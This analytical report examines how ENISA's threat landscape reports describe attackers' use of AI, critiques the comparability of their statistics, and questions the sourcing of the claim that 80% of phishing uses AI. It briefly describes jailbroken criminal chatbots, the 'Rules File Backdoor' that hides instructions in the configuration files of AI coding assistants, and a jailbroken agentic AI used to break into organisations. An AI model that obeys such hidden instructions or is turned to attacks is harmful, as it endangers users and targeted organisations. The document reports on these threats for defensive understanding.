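# ENISA's Threat Landscape reports on how cyber attackers use AI

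## How ENISA compiles its reports and what counts as evidence

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) publishes a yearly report on cyber threats to the EU, the ENISA Threat Landscape (ETL). The EU set up the agency in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. ENISA contributes to EU cyber policy, supports certification schemes for digital products and services, and helps member states prepare for attacks. Its threat reports go back to 2013. Since 2023, each edition has also covered attackers' use of generative AI, mainly large language models (LLMs), which write text and code and power products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

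ENISA (2025) describes the reports' intended readers in a methodology published that August. Senior decision-makers, up to board level, use the reports to set strategy. Security architects and threat hunters use them to learn about attackers' techniques, and incident responders look for signs of coming attacks. The reports are also meant to inform policy, so a percentage from an ETL can be repeated far from its original context. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*, an insurance trade article, Hinton (2026) notes that national regulators and company boards read the reports.

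In this report, an incident is one event in ENISA's dataset that harmed the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, systems or networks. An intrusion vector is how an attacker first gets in, for example through an unpatched software flaw. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access, money or information. Its main form is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal credentials or deliver malicious software. Vishing is phishing by voice. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, without breaking into anything. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data for extortion. Hacktivists attack for a political cause. A state-nexus group is a hacking group that national authorities or security companies have linked to a government.

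### From daily collection to the finished report

ENISA's analysts follow the cycle that intelligence services use. They settle the questions, collect material, process it, analyse it, publish, and gather feedback. The main question is which cyber threats EU member states face. For each incident, the analysts then try to answer nine narrower questions: whether it affected at least one member state, whether it crossed borders, which sectors it hit, which systems it hit, what impact it had, how the attackers carried it out, why they did it, whether there was a particular context, and what would counter the threat. None of the nine is specifically about AI, so analysts could record its use under the attackers' methods but are not required to.

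ENISA collects information every day from security companies, EU and national institutions, social media, disclosures of software flaws, and research. Most of this is public. ENISA adds anonymised information from member states and from its Cyber Partnership Programme, through which private partners share what they see. The methodology gives the example of finding out which ransomware attackers deploy most against EU organisations. Analysts consult the agency's own knowledge base, its contacts, and the "leak sites" where criminal gangs name their victims, so some of the numbers in an ETL rest partly on what criminals claim about themselves.

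Analysts grade this material with the Admiralty system, a two-character code. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if analysts cannot judge its reliability. The digit rates the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge its truth. The two ratings are independent, so a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source would get a B4. A separate score of high, medium or low measures how much the event matters for the EU. Analysts use the code and the score for a first triage, before they translate the material, put it into a common format and look for links between incidents.

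This grading is a safeguard, but readers do not see it. The footnotes in the opening chapters of the 2025 edition are web links with no grades. A reader cannot tell whether ENISA graded a given vendor report (a study by a company that sells security products, usually based on its own customers' data) B2 or D4.

The methodology describes four types of analytical technique: unaided expert judgement, structured analysis, quasi-quantitative analysis and empirical analysis. The ETL currently uses the first two. Structured analysis involves methodically testing one's own reasoning, such as by considering other explanations and looking for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis. The draft then goes through internal review, an expert group and management approval. The networks of national liaison officers and of national incident response teams also commented on the draft of the 2025 edition,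 as did partner companies.

Much of this work was still manual in 2025, and ENISA planned to automate more of it. By 2026 it had started using AI. ENISA (2026) states that AI gave limited support in collecting and processing data, that experts checked all the output, and that the report contains no AI-generated content.

### Counts, repeated findings and assessments

An ETL contains three kinds of statement, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

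ENISA does its own counting, using its own dataset. For instance, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) reports that DDoS attacks made up 76.7% of recorded incidents. Such figures depend on which incidents ENISA collected and how it sorted them.

Repeated findings are those ENISA takes from other sources. It marks many of them with the word "reportedly" and a footnote. The 2025 edition's best-known claim about AI, that over 80% of phishing emails used it to some extent, is a repeated finding. Such a finding is only as strong as the study behind it, and readers can judge that study only if the footnote cites the right one. ENISA edited the 2025 edition's references twice after publication.

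Assessments are ENISA's own judgements. The agency expresses them in words of estimative probability such as "likely" and "highly likely", a graded vocabulary from intelligence work. For example, Boutemeur and colleagues write that criminals targeted outside service providers, and that they "highly likely" did so because it made their attacks more efficient. An analyst inferred that motive from the cases rather than reading it from a dataset.

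ENISA does not always mark its assessments as such. The executive summary of the 2025 edition calls AI "a defining element of the threat landscape" without a source or a word of probability, so readers have to infer by elimination that this is an assessment. *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA's press release for the 2026 edition, says the agency expects attackers to make increasing use of emerging AI models, and this forecast is also unmarked.

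For AI, the most important omission in the overview chapter of the 2025 edition is a breakdown of incidents by use of AI. The chapter breaks incidents down by type, intrusion vector, malicious software, outcome and objective, and links several of these to kinds of attacker. But it doesn't give the share of EU incidents that involved an LLM or a cloned voice. Its statements about AI are therefore repeated findings and assessments, even where they appear next to counts. Similarly, the executive summary of the 2026 edition gives shares for incident types, objectives and sectors, but no number for the "continued integration" of AI into malicious activity. The 2023 and 2024 editions predate the current methodology, so this observation should not be extended to them.

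The 2026 edition suggests that ENISA could count few cases of AI use even if it tried. According to Hinton, ENISA identified the intrusion vector in only 5.2% of that edition's incidents of unauthorised access. In most cases it is already hard to establish that an attacker got in through a phishing email, and it is harder still to establish how somebody wrote the email.

### Periods and totals

Until recently, each ETL covered July to June, and ENISA's web page *Cyber Threats* still describes that schedule. The 2023 edition covers July 2022 to June 2023, and the 2024 edition covers the following twelve months. The 2025 edition, published on 1 October 2025, covers July 2024 to June 2025 and draws on 4,875 incidents. ENISA then switched to the calendar year. Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, reports that the 2026 edition draws on 8,257 incidents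 between 1 January and 31 December 2025.

Because of the move, the first half of 2025 falls into both of the latest editions, so the same incident can count in each. The year in the title also no longer matches the year of the data. The 2026 edition covers 2025, and ENISA published it on 22 September 2026, almost nine months after the reporting period ended.

The totals do not form a trend either. *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026*, a blog post (Hamlaoui, 2026), puts the 2024 edition at 11,079 incidents and attributes the drop to 4,875 to changes in method. A blog is weak evidence, but the explanation fits ENISA's description of the 2025 dataset as "selected and curated". It is more plausible than attacks on the EU falling by more than half in one year and then rising by more than two thirds. ENISA also changed how it groups threats. The *Cyber Threats* page still lists seven prime threats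 from an earlier edition, mostly kinds of attack, such as ransomware, malware and attacks on supply chains. The two latest editions organise their threat chapters mainly by kind of attacker.

### Why the percentages of two editions do not compare

Someone who lays the 2025 and 2026 editions side by side will find what look like dramatic shifts.

| Share | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
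| Phishing | about 60% of "observed cases" | 77.8%, no base in the executive summary |
| Exploited software flaws | 21.3% of "observed cases" | 60.4% of unauthorised-access incidents with a known vector |
| Break-ins | 17.8% "intrusions" plus 0.4% "unauthorised access", of all incidents | 39.5% "unauthorised access", of all incidents |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% of all incidents | 51.3% of all incidents |
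| Financial motive | 13.4% of all incidents | 29.3% of all incidents |

The first two rows, phishing and exploited flaws, come from a single breakdown in the 2025 edition that also includes botnets (9.9%), malicious applications (8%) and insiders (0.8%). The five shares add up to 100%, so each case has exactly one vector. The 2025 edition does not give the number of cases. The breakdown cannot cover all 4,875 incidents, because more than three quarters of those were DDoS attacks, so phishing could not have accounted for 60%. It must cover a smaller group in which analysts could identify a vector.

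In the 2026 edition the two figures add up to 138%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. Hinton found the base of the 60.4% in a parenthesis in the overview chapter and calculated how many incidents it covers. Unauthorised access makes up 39.5% of 8,257 incidents, or about 3,260. ENISA knew the vector in 5.2% of these, or about 170. Attackers exploited a flaw in 60.4% of the 170, or about 103 incidents, which is roughly 1.2% of the dataset. Hinton also makes the sensible point, which ENISA does not, that even the 170 are probably a skewed sample. An exploited flaw leaves traces that an investigator can identify, while a login with stolen credentials can be much harder to reconstruct.

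The meaning of the 77.8% is less clear from the executive summary, where it follows the words "phishing campaigns" in a sentence about social engineering. It probably means that phishing made up 77.8% of the social engineering ENISA recorded, which would be a different quantity from the 60% of a year earlier. Either way, these pairs of figures don't show that phishing grew by a third or that the exploitation of flaws nearly tripled.

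Even within a single edition, the ranking of attack vectors depends on whether one counts observed cases or known intrusions. Boutemeur and colleagues add that only 27% of the phishing cases led to a recorded intrusion, though the outcome of most of the others is unknown. Among the cases of exploited flaws, nearly 70% did. Out of 1,000 observed cases, then, about 600 would involve phishing, with about 162 known intrusions, and 213 would involve exploited flaws, with about 149. Defenders probably care about intrusions, and on that measure the two vectors are almost level. Retellings leave out most of this detail. KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025), a post by a company that sells anti-phishing training, reported 60% of "observed cases" as 60% of cyberattacks across Europe.

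The other rows of the table have simpler explanations. ENISA merged categories, which explains the apparent jump in unauthorised access from 0.4%. It also began tracking more kinds of cybercrime, adding data breaches and fraud. This raised the share of financially motivated incidents and lowered every other share. The DDoS share, for example, fell by a third, even though the number of attacks implied by the percentages rose from roughly 3,740 in the 2025 edition to 4,240 in the next. ENISA discloses these changes and maintains that they "did not substantially change the trends and rankings". Hinton agrees about the rankings but points out how far the shares moved.

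### Caveats that ENISA states itself

Boutemeur and colleagues call ENISA's 2025 edition a snapshot and warn that open sources and voluntary sharing do not give a complete picture. Because press reports are often vague about who was hit, 28.5% of the incidents have no identifiable sector. The data on foreign information manipulation come from the EU's diplomatic service, cover only activity with suspected links to Russia, and are illustrative. ENISA relies on national authorities and security companies when it links a group to a government.

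An ETL also covers espionage with a longer delay than ransomware or hacktivism. Ransomware gangs and hacktivists announce their own attacks, often at once, whereas espionage typically comes to light between six months and more than four years later. If state-nexus groups found a new use for AI in 2025, it may well be that the 2026 edition does not cover it.

ENISA also warns that more reporting of a threat does not necessarily mean the threat has grown, since it can reflect what the audience wants to read about. The warning is about threats in general, but it applies especially to AI, because security companies have commercial reasons to write about AI and the ETL has no count of its own to compare with theirs.

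## What the reports say attackers do with AI

Over four editions, ENISA went from describing attackers' use of AI as a concern to describing it as routine. ENISA (2023) listed a "surge in AI chatbots" among that year's main trends, but the entry covers how ChatGPT and its rivals change work and leisure, and doesn't mention attackers. A year later, ENISA (2024) named a criminal tool and two tasks that attackers used AI for. In the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues gave the topic its own subsection, "Predictable use of AI", with 34 footnotes. In the summary of the 2026 edition, ENISA describes the "continued integration" of AI by cybercriminals, state-nexus groups and the networks behind information manipulation.

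The agency's press releases use stronger language than the reports. *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, the release for the 2025 edition, uses the phrase "undeniable key trend" where the report uses "predictable". The reported cases are a better guide to what attackers do than the wording is, but only some are observed attacks. Others are demonstrations by researchers or products that criminals advertise to other criminals.

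### Phishing text

ENISA's 2023 report mostly forecast how attackers would use AI. It anticipated more targeted social engineering with AI "in the future", according to *EU Cybersecurity Agency Warns of Increased Cyber Risk Due to Generative AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The 2024 edition reported that attackers had used LLMs and tools such as FraudGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, to "co-author scam emails". The claim appears in ENISA's list of trends without a footnote or a named campaign.

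Boutemeur and colleagues add more product names, WormGPT and EscapeGPT, and describe such tools as retrained models or "jailbroken" ones, meaning someone has bypassed their safeguards. One footnote cites an update by the security company Trend Micro titled "Back to the Hype". The existence of these products shows that sellers expect demand, but not that the emails worked better. The 2025 edition's main evidence for the spread of AI in phishing is the figure of over 80 percent, which comes from a vendor report.

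Attackers can also scale up phishing without AI. Phishing-as-a-service platforms rent out ready-made kits that clone a company's login page and distribute the links. In the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues report that one platform, Darcula, impersonated more than 200 organisations and that its customers targeted victims in over a hundred countries. Another, Lucid, reached 169 targets in 88 countries. The 2025 summary attributes the "industrialisation" of phishing to these platforms, not to LLMs, and the 2026 summary likewise says that kits and services increasingly support phishing campaigns. By November 2026, Euronews had applied the term to AI in its headline *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). The kits probably account for some of the growth that readers might attribute to LLMs.

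### Voice and video impersonation

The best-known case is a fraud in Hong Kong. The 2025 edition cites a February 2024 CNN story about criminals who used a deepfake, a synthetic video or voice, of a chief financial officer. FIR Risk's *Europe's Threat Map and the Seven Threats That Define the Landscape*, a secondary summary of the 2024 edition, describes what is evidently the same case, in which a multinational lost over $25 million after attackers impersonated senior executives on video calls. The fraud took place outside the EU, months before the 2025 edition's reporting period began.

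It is one of seven references that Boutemeur and colleagues cite for their statement that attackers use AI, including deepfakes, in vishing and impersonation fraud. Of the other six, Europol's document on vishing and an analysis of investment scams are at least about fraud, one of two Trend Micro articles covers the abuse of generative AI in general, and a company blog post explains how voice cloning works. The remaining two are on other subjects, AkiraBot (a program that spams websites) and fake software repositories. The subsection describes no case of a cloned voice deceiving an organisation in the EU, though many such cases may exist.

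### Malware

For 2024, ENISA reported that attackers used LLMs to generate malicious scripts for PowerShell, the automation tool built into Windows. The 2025 edition uses the broader term "malware development" and cites four sources. One is a general article on malware and LLMs, and another is about BlackMamba, a program that security researchers, not attackers, built to demonstrate that malware could have an LLM rewrite its code.

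The other two concern actual attackers. The security company Proofpoint described a group known as TA547 that sent a credential-stealing program to German organisations. Another security company, Check Point, described FunkSec, a ransomware group that emerged in late 2024, as "powered by AI". Outsiders usually have to infer an LLM's role in writing malware from the code or from what the criminals say. Boutemeur and colleagues are more reserved than Check Point about FunkSec's use of AI. Their chapter on trends discusses FunkSec as a group that mixes political messages with extortion, and AI comes up in that discussion only in the titles of cited articles.

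### Reconnaissance and false identities

The evidence is better for reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. Boutemeur and colleagues write that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly as research assistants, which made the groups more productive. The groups also used the models for reconnaissance and for help evading tools that flag unusual behaviour. This information comes from Google and OpenAI, which can see what users ask their models. It is therefore good evidence of what attackers tried, but weaker evidence of whether the answers helped in a later attack.

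Russia is missing from that sentence, although Russia-nexus groups are prominent elsewhere in the edition. These groups may make little use of AI, or they may use models whose operators publish nothing. Two American companies' records of their own users are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Famous Chollima is a North Korean group that gets into companies through fraudulent hiring. In observed operations, it used AI to create convincing LinkedIn profiles and communicate with its targets. ENISA cites an account by one target, the training company KnowBe4, of how a fake IT worker from North Korea tried to infiltrate it. AI helps with the parts that would otherwise give the applicant away, such as a thin online history or clumsy English, but a person still has to apply for the job.

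### Information manipulation

ENISA made its most prominent early claim about AI in *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*, the press release for the 2023 edition, published before the European elections of June 2024. The release quotes the agency's director, Juhan Lepassaar, on secure infrastructure and trustworthy information, but his statement doesn't mention AI. In the report's list of trends, ENISA called AI-enabled manipulation and "cheap fakes", which are misleading clips made with simple editing, a continuing "cause for concern". It supported this by saying that the debate about them had "heated up", which is evidence that experts were worried but not that anyone had run such a campaign.

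The next edition covered the months up to and including the elections. ENISA had observed AI-enabled manipulation, but "still on a limited -albeit evolving - scale", and thought that some of those responsible were experimenting with what AI could do. The threat was milder than the previous year's headline had suggested. Analysts may have missed a good deal, since LLM-generated text isn't labelled as such.

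The gravest case in the 2025 edition is from Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies presented declassified findings about Russian-linked operations. Boutemeur and colleagues date the annulment to November 2024, though the court press release they cite is from 6 December. They list "AI-driven misinformation" together with coordinated social media campaigns and alleged cyberattacks, so readers can't tell from the passage how much AI contributed. They also place the case in the subsection on converging threat groups rather than the one on AI.

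### AI as a lure and as a target

Criminals also exploit the popularity of AI by spreading malware through fake websites for tools such as Kling AI and DeepSeek-R1. Boutemeur and colleagues cite several security companies that observed such campaigns, which work whether or not the criminals use AI. The edition also covers attacks on AI systems, including both real incidents and demonstrations by researchers. Attackers reportedly planted malicious code in machine-learning models and software packages on public platforms. The "Rules File Backdoor" is a method that researchers found for hiding instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants. The report states that, on public evidence, people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. The ENISA press release omits this comparison from its passage on AI and says that attacks on the AI supply chain "are on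 the rise".

### CERT-EU's report on 2025

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, offers a useful check on ENISA's reports because it handles attacks on those institutions directly. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) covers the same calendar year as ENISA's 2026 edition. About a quarter of the malicious activity in its dataset concerned the institutions themselves, and the rest concerned their wider surroundings, such as suppliers, partners and the software they use.

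The two bodies broadly agree on social engineering. CERT-EU found that attackers increasingly used AI for voice cloning, personalised phishing text and deepfakes of officials. Its example, however, is an October 2025 email campaign by a group linked to China. The emails used various invented identities and were written in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Analysts thought an LLM was likely involved because of the campaign's pace, variety and "incoherent decision-making". A more careful attacker would leave fewer such signs, so the known cases may over-represent clumsy use.

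Email spearphishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation, fell from 41% of initial access techniques in 2024 to 31% in 2025, while voice phishing rose. In CERT-EU's main example of voice phishing, a criminal group called UNC6040 phoned employees of service providers, pretended that urgent IT checks were under way, and talked them into approving malicious apps inside Salesforce, a customer database service. The campaign affected more than 90 organisations. CERT-EU's account of it doesn't mention AI, so the example doesn't support attributing the rise to voice cloning. CERT-EU also warns that comparisons with 2024 are less reliable because it expanded its monitoring in 2025.

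CERT-EU dealt with nine significant incidents in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in seven of them and through a service provider in another, and CERT-EU could not determine how the ninth began. Phishing was among the methods attackers tried most often, but CERT-EU judged that it had little success for the number of attempts. Most of the AI use that ENISA and CERT-EU describe serves to persuade people, but persuasion did not cause the most harm in these incidents. Nine incidents are few, and the EU institutions may block phishing better than a typical company does. The data also predate the frontier models of 2026 that can find and exploit flaws.

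Europol, the EU's police agency, is not fully independent of ENISA's reports. Staff from its cybercrime centre supported the 2025 edition, and ENISA acknowledges Europol in the 2026 edition. Where Europol and ENISA agree about how criminals use AI, they may be drawing on the same material.

### Better operations or new capabilities

Boutemeur and colleagues write that until recently, attackers used consumer-grade AI tools to "augment existing operations, rather than achieve breakthrough capabilities". They single out the arrival of "stand-alone malicious AI systems" in 2025 as a particular concern. The subsection doesn't define either side of this distinction, but a simple way to apply it is to ask whether the attackers could have done the same thing without AI, given more time or more people.

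| Example | Kind of evidence | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | Reported use, no named campaign | Yes, but more slowly |
| Research with Gemini and ChatGPT | Observed use, reported by the providers | Yes, with more hours of work |
| Famous Chollima's false profiles | Observed operations | Yes, but with more effort for each identity |
| Deepfake executives in Hong Kong | Observed fraud | Hardly, on a video call |
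| FunkSec's ransomware | Observed group; Check Point reports the AI use | Yes, for skilled programmers |
| BlackMamba | Researchers' demonstration | Yes, malware that rewrites itself is older than LLMs |
| Xanthorox | Alleged product | Unclear |

Most of the examples fit ENISA's description of improved operations, but the Hong Kong fraud fits less well. Criminals have long impersonated executives by email, and a sensible employee who doubted such an email would ask to speak to the sender. A convincing deepfake defeats that check. ENISA doesn't present the case as a breakthrough, but it comes closer to one than the other observed attacks in the table.

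FunkSec raises the separate question of whose capabilities count. Criminals already had ransomware, but if AI lets people who could not program produce it, those people have gained a capability, and their victims face an attacker who would not otherwise have existed. ENISA's distinction works for the threat landscape as a whole but is less useful for describing who can take part in it.

Xanthorox, the 2025 edition's example of a stand-alone system, is the weakest example in the report. Boutemeur and colleagues write of "allegedly stand-alone" systems when they name it, but they omit "allegedly" in the opening paragraph of the same subsection, where they express their concern. Their source for Xanthorox is a web page by a company that prepares people for security exams, and they name no attack in which anyone used the system. This is weak support for their conclusion that such systems "likely"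 indicate a move towards customised tools on local servers.

If the trend is real, the main change is where the model runs. An attacker who asks ChatGPT for help leaves records with OpenAI, while one who runs a model on a private server leaves none with any provider. The private model may be no more capable than ChatGPT, and is quite possibly less capable. But reports like those of Google and OpenAI, which supply the best evidence in the 2025 edition, would no longer cover attackers who use one. A fall in reported misuse could therefore mean that attackers had switched to private models rather than stopped using AI.

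CERT-EU's report describes the most serious candidate for a new capability. In September 2025, a group reportedly linked to China used a jailbroken "agentic" AI system, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to target 30 organisations in technology, finance, manufacturing and government. The system broke in autonomously in a small number of cases. CERT-EU says only that the campaign "likely" used agentic AI, and the claim is hard to check because its footnote cites a Google article about voice phishing. ENISA's 2025 edition doesn't cover the case because its reporting period ended in June.

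By the test used here, even this was an improved operation, because human hackers break into such organisations too. AI changes how many skilled people an attacker needs. Boutemeur and colleagues had already written that the wide availability of AI creates "a new level of scalability" for attackers, citing a blog post by the security company Group-IB. If agents start to succeed more often, scale alone could matter more to defenders than whether any technique is new.

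## The claim that over 80 percent of phishing uses AI, and the quality of the sources

ENISA's most quoted figure on AI comes from a statistic about one company's customers. In the AI subsection of the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues write that over 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent". They cite a report by KnowBe4, which sells an email filter and anti-phishing training. The executive summary makes the much broader claim that, by early 2025, AI-supported phishing campaigns reportedly made up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide".

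The summary's claim is broader than the one in the AI subsection. It covers campaigns rather than emails, and social engineering, which also includes impersonation on video calls and fake job applications, rather than just phishing. It also describes activity worldwide rather than one company's data, and omits the words "to some extent" and the footnote. The summary almost certainly relies on the same KnowBe4 report, because the AI subsection contains no other figure of this kind. But an email filter doesn't record phone calls, so even a perfect measurement by KnowBe4 could not have supported the wider claim.

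ENISA used the wider version in its press release, and others repeated it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* presented it as a claim by the agency. CADE's *ENISA report warns of rising cyber threats across europe* dropped "reportedly" and wrote of "social engineering incidents globally", which sounds as if ENISA had counted them. In October 2025, KnowBe4 quoted the press release on its own blog, above an advertisement for one of its anti-phishing products. The post credits ENISA and doesn't mention KnowBe4's own report, so a customer would take the claim for a public agency's independent finding.

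### What KnowBe4 measured

The exact figure in KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) is 82.6% of phishing emails between 15 September 2024 and 14 February 2025. For the whole of 2024 it was 73.8%. The report's headline wording is that these emails "utilized AI", while KnowBe4's press release for the report (2025) used the phrase "exhibited some use of AI", which is close to ENISA's "to some extent".

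The data come from KnowBe4 Defend, a filter that customers add to the one built into Microsoft 365. KnowBe4 does not disclose how many emails it analysed or how it decided that an email involved AI. The second omission is more serious because nobody can tell with certainty from a text whether an LLM wrote it, so any such percentage depends on the detector used and its error rate.

The meaning of "some use" is also unclear. An LLM might have written the whole message or only corrected the grammar. In one attack that KnowBe4 describes, criminals padded the code of a ransomware attachment with AI-generated text to confuse security scanners. The victim would never read that text. Yet Boutemeur and colleagues cite the 80% figure to support the statement that attackers use LLMs "to craft more convincing phishing emails".

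Much of KnowBe4's report is about "polymorphic" phishing, in which attackers send many emails that differ only in small details, so that filters cannot match them to known examples. KnowBe4 found AI use in 90.9% of these emails. Its examples include subject lines that end in random characters, which a simple script can produce without an LLM. If KnowBe4's detector treats variation as a sign of AI, the figure includes many emails that were varied by ordinary scripts.

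AI use and polymorphism overlap heavily in KnowBe4's own numbers. The company puts the share of polymorphic attacks in 2024 at 76.4%. If 90.9% of these used AI, they account for about 69 of the 73.8 percentage points, and only about 18% of the remaining emails used AI. This doesn't prove that the detector confuses the two, since attackers who use AI may also be the ones who vary their emails. The 76.4% is itself doubtful, because a yearly share cannot exceed the share in every single month, and the highest monthly value in the report's chart of polymorphic emails is 74.3%. The chart may cover a narrower group of emails, but its title doesn't indicate one.

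### Emails sent and break-ins achieved

Infosecurity Magazine reported ENISA's 60% for phishing as a share of "observed intrusions". This figure can't be multiplied by the 80% to conclude that AI is involved in 48% of all intrusions, because the two percentages describe different sets of phishing. KnowBe4 counted emails sent to its customers over five months. ENISA counted observed cases affecting the EU over twelve months, and one case can be a campaign of thousands of emails or a single phone call.

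Only 27% of the phishing cases counted in the 60% are known to have led to an intrusion, so the 60% is not a share of successful break-ins either. ENISA published no figure for AI use in the cases that led to an intrusion, so the AI share of successful phishing could be almost any value.

If attackers use AI in 80% of phishing emails, AI's share of successful phishing could still be much lower or higher than 80%. As an example with invented success rates, suppose that attackers send 10,000 phishing emails and use AI for 8,000. If one in 1,000 of the AI emails succeeds, and one in 100 of the others does because they include more carefully targeted messages, AI accounts for 8 of 28 successes, or 29%. If the AI emails instead succeed three times as often as the others, AI accounts for 92%.

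A threefold advantage is plausible for some kinds of AI phishing. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for information connected to each person's email address and automatically generated a tailored email. Participants clicked on these emails almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails. The advantage held whether humans or LLMs had written the generic emails, which suggests that it came from the personal details and not merely from fluent machine-written text.

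Most real attackers do not seem to have reached that level. In *Phishing Trends Report*, published by the security training company Hoxhunt, Baker and Cartier (2026) found that automatic personalisation was already fairly common but often failed. Some emails reached their targets with placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" still in the text, and the number of such mistakes did not decline in 2025.

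### Independent measurements

The best-documented estimate comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the security company Barracuda. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers did not know which emails an LLM had written, so they used the older emails to estimate their detectors' errors. Humans almost certainly wrote the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flags as AI-generated counts as a false alarm.

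The researchers calibrated three detectors in this way and tested them on emails they had generated with LLMs. All three showed a steady rise in LLM-generated email after ChatGPT's release. According to the most precise one, LLMs generated at least 51% of spam in April 2025, but only about 14% of business email compromise, a type of fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee, such as a chief financial officer, to transfer money.

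The gap between 51% and 14% suggests that the more targeted kind of attack relied less on AI-generated text. Part of the gap may come from the detectors, which generally do worse on short texts, and fraudulent payment requests are often short. Neither category is the same as KnowBe4's "phishing", since spam, for instance, includes unwanted advertising.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The AI-generated emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but did not convey more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently so attackers could test which wording worked best. In a summary by Columbia Engineering, Hao concludes that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy. This supports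 ENISA's view that AI has mostly improved existing operations.

Baker and Cartier instead studied emails that had got past companies' filters and that employees then reported. The share with signs of AI stayed below 5% every month from January to November 2025, then jumped from 4% in November to 56% in December and fell to 40% in January 2026. They looked for signs such as polished grammar, emojis next to the call to action, boxes with rounded corners, and tidy labels like "Main Content" hidden in an email's code.

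The method misses emails in which an attacker has pasted LLM-written text into an old template. It can also wrongly count emails with tidy code written by a human. November's sample was smaller than the other two, though its result was in line with earlier months. It seems more likely that a few mass campaigns adopted similar AI-made templates than that half the world's phishers changed their habits within a few weeks, because the suspicious emails shared the same design elements whichever company they impersonated.

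| Source | Emails studied | How the source identified AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowBe4 | Phishing emails from its own filter, September 2024 to February 2025 | Not disclosed | 82.6% |
| Hao and colleagues | Unsolicited and malicious emails from Barracuda, February 2022 to April 2025 | Text detectors calibrated on emails from before ChatGPT | 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise in April 2025 |
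| Baker and Cartier | Emails that passed filters and that employees reported | Clues in wording, layout and code | Under 5% until November 2025, 56% in December, 40% in January 2026 |

The periods covered by KnowBe4 and Hoxhunt overlap in January and early February 2025. KnowBe4 found AI in over 80% of phishing emails, and Hoxhunt found it in under 5%. Different definitions can explain some of this gap. KnowBe4 may have counted any trace of AI, while Hoxhunt counted only obvious ones. Hoxhunt also relies on employees to notice suspicious emails, and they may miss the most polished ones.

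LLMs were clearly in wide use for malicious email by spring 2025, but neither of the other measurements comes near 80% for the period ENISA describes. The 80% figure also has the least documented method of the three.

The share has probably risen since. Security MEA's *Knowbe4 Reports 86% of Phishing Attacks are Now AI-Driven* gives KnowBe4's figure for a six-month period up to early 2026. The number has barely moved, though "AI-driven" sounds much stronger than "some use of AI". Such percentages become less informative as AI spreads. Many office workers now let an LLM correct their emails, so counting grammar correction would also classify much legitimate mail as AI-supported.

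### Reliance on security companies

KnowBe4 is a typical source for the AI subsection of the 2025 edition. At least 23 of the subsection's 34 footnotes cite companies that sell security products, and another four cite Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Europol is the only public authority cited. Relying on these companies is hard to avoid because they operate the email filters, investigate break-ins and run the AI services that attackers use. ENISA has no comparable view of private mailboxes.

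The fact that security companies gain from alarming numbers is not enough reason to dismiss their findings. Hoxhunt also sells protection against phishing, but Baker and Cartier reported their low figures for most of 2025 as a correction to "hyped-up marketing campaigns". Barracuda gave its data to university researchers and published the 14% figure alongside the 51%. Hoxhunt and Barracuda both explained how they identified AI use, so readers can see where their estimates might be wrong, which they can't do with KnowBe4's report.

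KnowBe4's figure would not get the top rating for information on ENISA's own grading scale, because no other source confirms it. ENISA used the word "reportedly", which shows that the number is second-hand but not that it comes from a company that sells email filters. ENISA could have made the weakness clear by writing "according to KnowBe4, which did not publish its method".

### The faulty footnotes

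The 2025 edition also had a more basic problem with its sources. Christian Dietrich and Raphael Springer, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany, checked the links in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025. According to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on an investigation by the magazine Der Spiegel, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, or about 5%. That report is evidently the 2025 edition, which appeared in October and has 492 footnotes.

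Some dead links are normal because web pages move. The researchers suspected AI because of what the addresses looked like. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls this group Midnight Blizzard. An LLM inventing a plausible address might well combine Microsoft's website with the group's more common name, a mistake that a person copying the address from a browser would not make.

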